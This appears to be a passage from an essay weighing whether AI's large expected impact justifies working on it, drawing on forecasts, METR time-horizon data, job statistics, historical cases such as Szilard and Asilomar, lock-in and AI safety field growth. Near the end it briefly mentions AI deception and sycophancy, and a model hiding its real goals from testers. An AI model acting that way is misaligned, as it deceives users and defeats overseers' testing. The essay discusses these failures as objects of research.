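Comparing the world with a particular piece of work to the world without it avoids both problems. A year spent testing AI systems for dangerous behavior has the same effect whether we call AI one development or ten. But this comparison requires estimating how much difference the work would make, and the argument from large impacts was attractive partly because it seemed to work without such an estimate.

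AI Impacts also questioned how useful size is for ranking problems that are all big. Size is enough to show that nobody should spend half an hour choosing a flavor of jam. It is much less useful for comparing work on AI with work on making institutions function well, since both are vaguely big and one person's effect on either is likely to be tiny. So AI Impacts thought the calculation should include ease of influence as a quantity as important as the stakes. In the five-step version, ease of influence is only a possible exception, dismissed because AI currently looks tractable.

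Grace and Young's 2024 version argues from large impacts to large risks, so it concerns danger rather than where effort is worthwhile. They offer electricity as a counterexample. AI is a large bundle of technologies, so its impact will naturally be large. Producing electricity worldwide also has an enormous impact compared with stopping, but we don't consider electricity companies an existential risk. The arrival of electricity was a large change too, and it didn't threaten humanity with extinction. This answers a defender who says that electricity is familiar and that danger comes from large changes rather than large effects as such. At most, the argument shows that big changes leave room for big harms, which is a weak reason to expect a catastrophe. The objection is weaker against Ngo's version, because people in the early days of electricity might still have benefited from studying how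 to direct it, even though it wasn't going to kill them.

### Which work follows

Someone who accepts the argument still has to decide what to do. In 2021, Clarke distinguished general arguments for shaping AI from specific ones, and thought the strongest case available at the time was fairly general. The distinction came up during work on a survey, published that June, of ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Clarke had heard people reject the whole longtermist case for working on AI because there was so much disagreement about which scenarios were plausible. That disagreement is much less of a problem for a general argument than for one that depends on a single scenario.

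General arguments are robust because they depend on fewer details. If ten different scenarios would each make AI worth working on, a general argument holds if any one of them is right. Clarke also noted that if the best arguments are general, people should spread their efforts widely, whereas a convincing threat model would justify concentrating on the danger it describes. Yet introductory material in effective altruism usually started with the alignment problem, and sometimes with one particular story about it. Clarke wanted this to change, because newcomers who found the story implausible might dismiss AI altogether.

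A commenter agreed that the general argument was the most likely to be correct, but pointed out that it gives little idea of how to solve the problem. Someone who knows only that human activity has probably upset the climate, for example, would have to learn that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth before they knew to cut emissions, remove the gases from the air or look for a way to cool the planet. Clarke suggested giving people the general argument as a reason to care about AI and then explaining specific dangers to those who wanted to help.

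The commenter replied with a story in which Alice, an AI safety researcher, tells Bob that AGI is fairly likely to be built in the next century and will have a huge impact. Bob is convinced. He thinks people should make sure that AGI doesn't discriminate against people of color and that armies don't use it, because if one army did, others would have to follow, and wars would become far more destructive. Alice is pleased and sets him to work on training AI from human feedback so that it doesn't pursue unintended goals. The commenter thought that Alice had tricked Bob and that, given what convinced him, he ought to be campaigning against military AI.

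The commenter compared this to a motte and bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged but then acts as though they had established a more ambitious one. Here the modest claim is that AI will have a huge impact, so we should influence it, and the ambitious one is that Bob should work on learning from human feedback. Clarke accepted that a person convinced by one danger should work on that danger, and not on whatever others in AI safety tell them to do. But Clarke had intended the argument to be too general to clearly favor any particular kind of work. People could accept it first and then think carefully about what might go wrong and how to prevent it. The commenter did not object to this.

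Their agreement limits the role of the general argument. It can give Bob a reason to look into AI, and he might well end up working on alignment, but only after someone has shown him that misaligned AI is a serious danger. Alice can't show this just by pointing to the size of AI's impact.

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, has proposed something close to the broad range of work that Clarke's reasoning supports. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, argued that the movement should take on the task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well. Besides alignment, this would include work on:

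- the character of AI systems;
- the welfare of AI systems, and their economic and political rights;
- AI's effects on persuasion and on people's ability to find out what is true;
- the danger that a small group of people will use AI to seize power;
- the governance of space.

He judged that the other problems raised by AGI, taken together, were at least as important as technical alignment and biological risks. They were also more neglected. By 2025 some employers were offering new technical safety researchers around a million dollars a year, including equity, while there was almost no route into several of the other areas. He therefore thought that an extra person would generally do more good in one of the other areas than in technical safety.

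MacAskill's argument is much fuller than Ngo's sentence because he compared neglectedness as well as scale. He was less sure about tractability. The new areas had few organizations or training programs, so he expected most interested people to pursue other careers for now and switch later. He acknowledged that his case would look very weak to someone who thought an AI takeover highly likely, since reducing that risk would then matter more than almost anything else. He suggested that about 15% of people in effective altruism should work mainly outside its traditional causes, rising to 30% or more over time, and he wanted work on global health and animal welfare to continue.

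MacAskill also cautioned against treating AI as a single cause. He preferred to think of it as a set of predictions that affect most things a person might care about. Someone working on global poverty, for example, could study how to share the benefits of AI with the poorest people. On this view, a large impact may be a reason to do one's existing work differently rather than leave it for AI safety.

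Other writers rank the risks differently, based on tractability and evidence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) puts job losses and the concentration of power, which it classes as observable, above misaligned superintelligence, which it classes as speculative. Its ranking overlaps with MacAskill's concern about power but places alignment much lower. Visible problems are easier to study, and their remedies are easier to test. But a danger that appears only in more capable systems would leave little early evidence, so ranking by evidence may underrate it even when the stakes are very high.

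Magnus Vinding, who writes about how to reduce suffering, doubts that altruists should prioritize AI. *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* is his response to an essay in which Lukas Gloor argued that people could expect to do the most good by focusing on AI. Vinding accepted that AI poses many serious risks, but thought Gloor had not considered opportunity cost carefully enough, meaning the good that the same people could do elsewhere. There are other serious risks, many of which nobody has considered yet.

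Like the commenter on Clarke's post, Vinding suspected a motte and bailey. It's very plausible that biological humans as we know them won't be the main force shaping the distant future. Wanting to influence such a future is hardly different from wanting to influence the long-term future in general. It doesn't follow that people should try to shape a small set of AI systems whose goals might determine everything else, though he thought people often drew that conclusion.

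Vinding recommended more basic research into what altruists should prioritize, including what the long-term future might look like and how best to influence it. This resembles Ngo's conclusion, except that Vinding didn't assume the answer would involve AI. The calculation about the study also applies to his proposal. If a broad inquiry costs 2 units and has more than a 4% chance of finding something worth 50, it is worth doing, even if it finds a reason to work on something other than AI.

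## What forecasts, economic data and history say about the premises

The argument from large impacts depends on two factual premises: that AGI will be at least as big a change as the industrial revolution, and that people can influence how the change goes. There is a lot of recent evidence on the first, most of it indirect. Evidence on the second comes mainly from history and a few examples of people influencing AI today.

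### How big the industrial revolution was

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated how fast the world's output per person has grown since 1500. The last column shows how long output per person would take to double at each rate.

| Period | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.05% | about 1,400 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.54% | about 130 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.30% | about 54 |
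| 1950–1973 | 2.92% | about 24 |
| 1973–2001 | 1.41% | about 50 |

Growth between 1870 and 1913 was 26 times as fast as before 1820, but it sped up slowly. Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, estimated that British output per person grew by only about 0.35% a year from 1780 to 1801, when cotton mills and steam engines were already spreading. An economist looking for the industrial revolution in those figures could easily have missed it, so a technology's modest economic effects in its early years are weak evidence of how large those effects will eventually be.

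If AI caused an economic jump as big as the industrial revolution, it could raise the growth rate by the same number of percentage points or by the same multiple. Industrialization added 1.25 percentage points to the annual growth rate of output per person, which multiplied that rate by 26. Adding 1.25 points to the 1973–2001 rate would make output per person double about every 26 years, while multiplying the rate by 26 would make it double in a little over two years. Either would satisfy the weak version of the argument, but only the first resembles growth that people have experienced.

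### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) and members of the public how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Respondents used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10.

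On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, the level of electricity, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Electricity was only one part of industrialization, so the weak version probably requires Level 9 or above. Experts gave that a 35% chance, and superforecasters gave it 31.5%.

Most of the panel could still accept the premise despite these numbers, because it is about what AGI will do whenever it arrives. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they would, the median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, well below the 35% for an impact of Level 9 or more by 2040. The comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians. But the panel seems to think AI could rival agriculture before it meets the survey's strict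 definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

The panel may also have been too cautious. Nine months earlier, 264 of the experts and superforecasters had answered the same question. Between the two surveys, their average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The survey also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

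### What AI can do, and what it has done to jobs

METR's measure is called a time horizon. It gives models tasks that human experts have also attempted, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. In simplified form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, b is how steeply success falls as t increases, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

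The speed of the trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A longer horizon also doesn't always mean a proportionate gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

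Even specialists have found it hard to predict this progress a year ahead. In January, Cotra forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for the previous leader, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast, although the tasks had changed.

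The main question for the size premise is whether success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. The test tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The human completion times also come from people new to the task, who take longer than someone who already knows the project.

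Tests closer to real work have given less impressive results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed AI evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful. But it also reports that the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

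In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work followed METR's trend, they would be only about a year and a half behind the projections. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. If that continues, the lag will get longer.

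Employment data show some possible effects of AI, but nothing on the scale of an industrial revolution. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, mainly because companies hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

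AI may not be the whole cause, since the gap shrinks after controlling for education and some of the trends began before generative AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. Both findings could be right, because young people can move from exposed jobs into other work without becoming unemployed. Neither is strong evidence about AGI, which could do far more than the systems these companies are using.

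### Whether AI is a normal technology

The best-known skeptics of rapid change accept the premise that AI's impact will be large, but dispute how quickly it will come. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, consider AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan divided the process into four stages: improving the models, building products, early adoption and reorganizing work. He expected the last stage to take decades and thought it had not really begun, even in software.

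Narayanan's main example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced their steam engines with electric ones. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan also found that AI agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

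MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect much faster change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argued that AI could produce a century of technological progress within a decade, because AI's contribution to research is growing far faster than the number of human researchers. If everything sped up tenfold, the 40 years that factories needed would become four. But some steps depend on people and institutions. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years no matter how quickly someone invents the drug.

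Narayanan made an exception for a future break with past trends, for example if AI began improving itself without human researchers. Evidence on this has since become stronger. METR examined confidential company information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

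Tom Davidson, a colleague of MacAskill and Moorhouse at the research organization Forethought, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) described a loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The doubling in speed suggests that the first link is strong, but the second could still weaken if researchers run short of computing power for experiments.

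Even if AI improves itself, hospitals, courts and factories may still be slow to change. But *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that gradual effects at first wouldn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

The dispute matters more for what people should do about AI than for whether the weak version is true. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan on the same ideas, advises policymakers to improve society's resilience and help AI spread. That makes sense if people will have decades to notice and correct mistakes. If a century of change happens in ten years, they will have to make more of the important decisions in advance, with less information.

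### Two attempts to steer a technology

Garfinkel doubted that anyone early in the industrial revolution could have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. In two twentieth-century cases, scientists who saw a danger early and tried to address it had more success, though neither case is a clear example of long-term influence.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939, Szilard asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish measurements showing whether a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to wait. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published in March and April. By the end of April, German scientists had written to their government about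 nuclear explosives.

Szilard did better in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. American journals also began holding back papers on uranium. In Germany, Walther Bothe got the wrong result for graphite, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the project also lacked money and political support.

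The secrecy lasted only a few years, and it inadvertently alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov. In 1942 he noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Even a short delay could have had a permanent effect if it kept Germany from getting the bomb during the war, but nobody knows whether it did. Szilard had also helped to start the American project, through the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in 1939. In 1945 he tried and failed to stop the use of the bomb on Japanese cities.

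The second episode concerned recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, fearing that altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers largely complied. The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded.

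The institutes relaxed many of the restrictions within a few years because the experiments turned out to be safer than Berg and others had feared. The system of oversight lasted longer, and American universities still have committees that review such research. Asilomar is therefore an example of a small group creating an institution that lasted for half a century, though there may not have been a disaster for the group to prevent.

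Conditions were also unusually favorable for a voluntary pause. The researchers knew one another, many depended on the same funder, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. AI companies are competing for customers and investment, so they would lose much more by pausing. Szilard's case is closer to theirs in this respect, since one group's refusal to cooperate was enough to defeat his first attempt.

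### Lock-in

Influence would last much longer if AI made some decisions permanent. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel considered this possibility and cited the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War as events that had shaped later generations. But apart from the major religions, he could think of few outcomes that had lasted for many centuries, and even fewer whose long-term value people could have predicted. It is also hard to know what to make permanent when everything around it will change. He thought irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely anytime soon, even if progress was rapid.

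Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that history may be a poor guide to how long future institutions could last. Institutions usually change because people die, forget, disagree or lose power. An AGI could store a set of goals exactly, make many copies of itself and check them for errors. If AGIs like this ran an institution that no rival could overthrow, it might keep the same goals for millions of years. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing lasts, but it doesn't answer Garfinkel's other concern, that we may not know what is worth preserving. Preserving the wrong goals would also do much more harm if they lasted that long. Someone who accepts both the lock-in argument and Garfinkel's concern has a reason to work on preventing lock-in.

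Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) proposes a way to have influence without anything having to become permanent. AI will probably transform several parts of society before superintelligence arrives, and the order matters. For example, if AI first improves how people find information and make decisions together, they will be better prepared for later dangers. Early changes are also easier to predict today than late ones, and people in the future will be too late to influence them.

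This suggestion makes foresight easier, since it requires predicting only the next change. But the benefit has to last through each later change. If half of it carried over at each of three later changes, only an eighth would remain. Forethought also says it is less sure which changes will come first than that the question is important.

### Influence on AI today

People can influence the next AI product. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. If nobody had designed those tests, the company might have released the model. But by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra will have a lasting effect only if it changes how OpenAI trains later models or leads other companies to adopt similar standards.

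Research results can last longer because other people can reuse them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If these methods also work on larger models, every developer could use them. However, people already knew how to measure these failures. People who accept the second species argument worry about a harder problem, a model that hides its real goals from its testers.

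AI safety is much less neglected than in 2018, when Garfinkel counted fewer than a hundred people working on it with a long-term focus. Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time, around 600 of them on technical research. These figures suggest that the field grew about elevenfold in seven years, though McAleese didn't limit his count to people interested in the distant future.

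Growth on that scale reduces the value of one more person if the most useful projects get done first. If the value of the field's work rises with the logarithm of its size, so that each doubling adds the same amount, an extra person in 2025 would contribute about one-eleventh as much as one in 2018. This estimate may be too low, because researchers can now test a proposed safety method on models that do days of skilled work, while in 2018 they had nothing close to AGI to experiment on.
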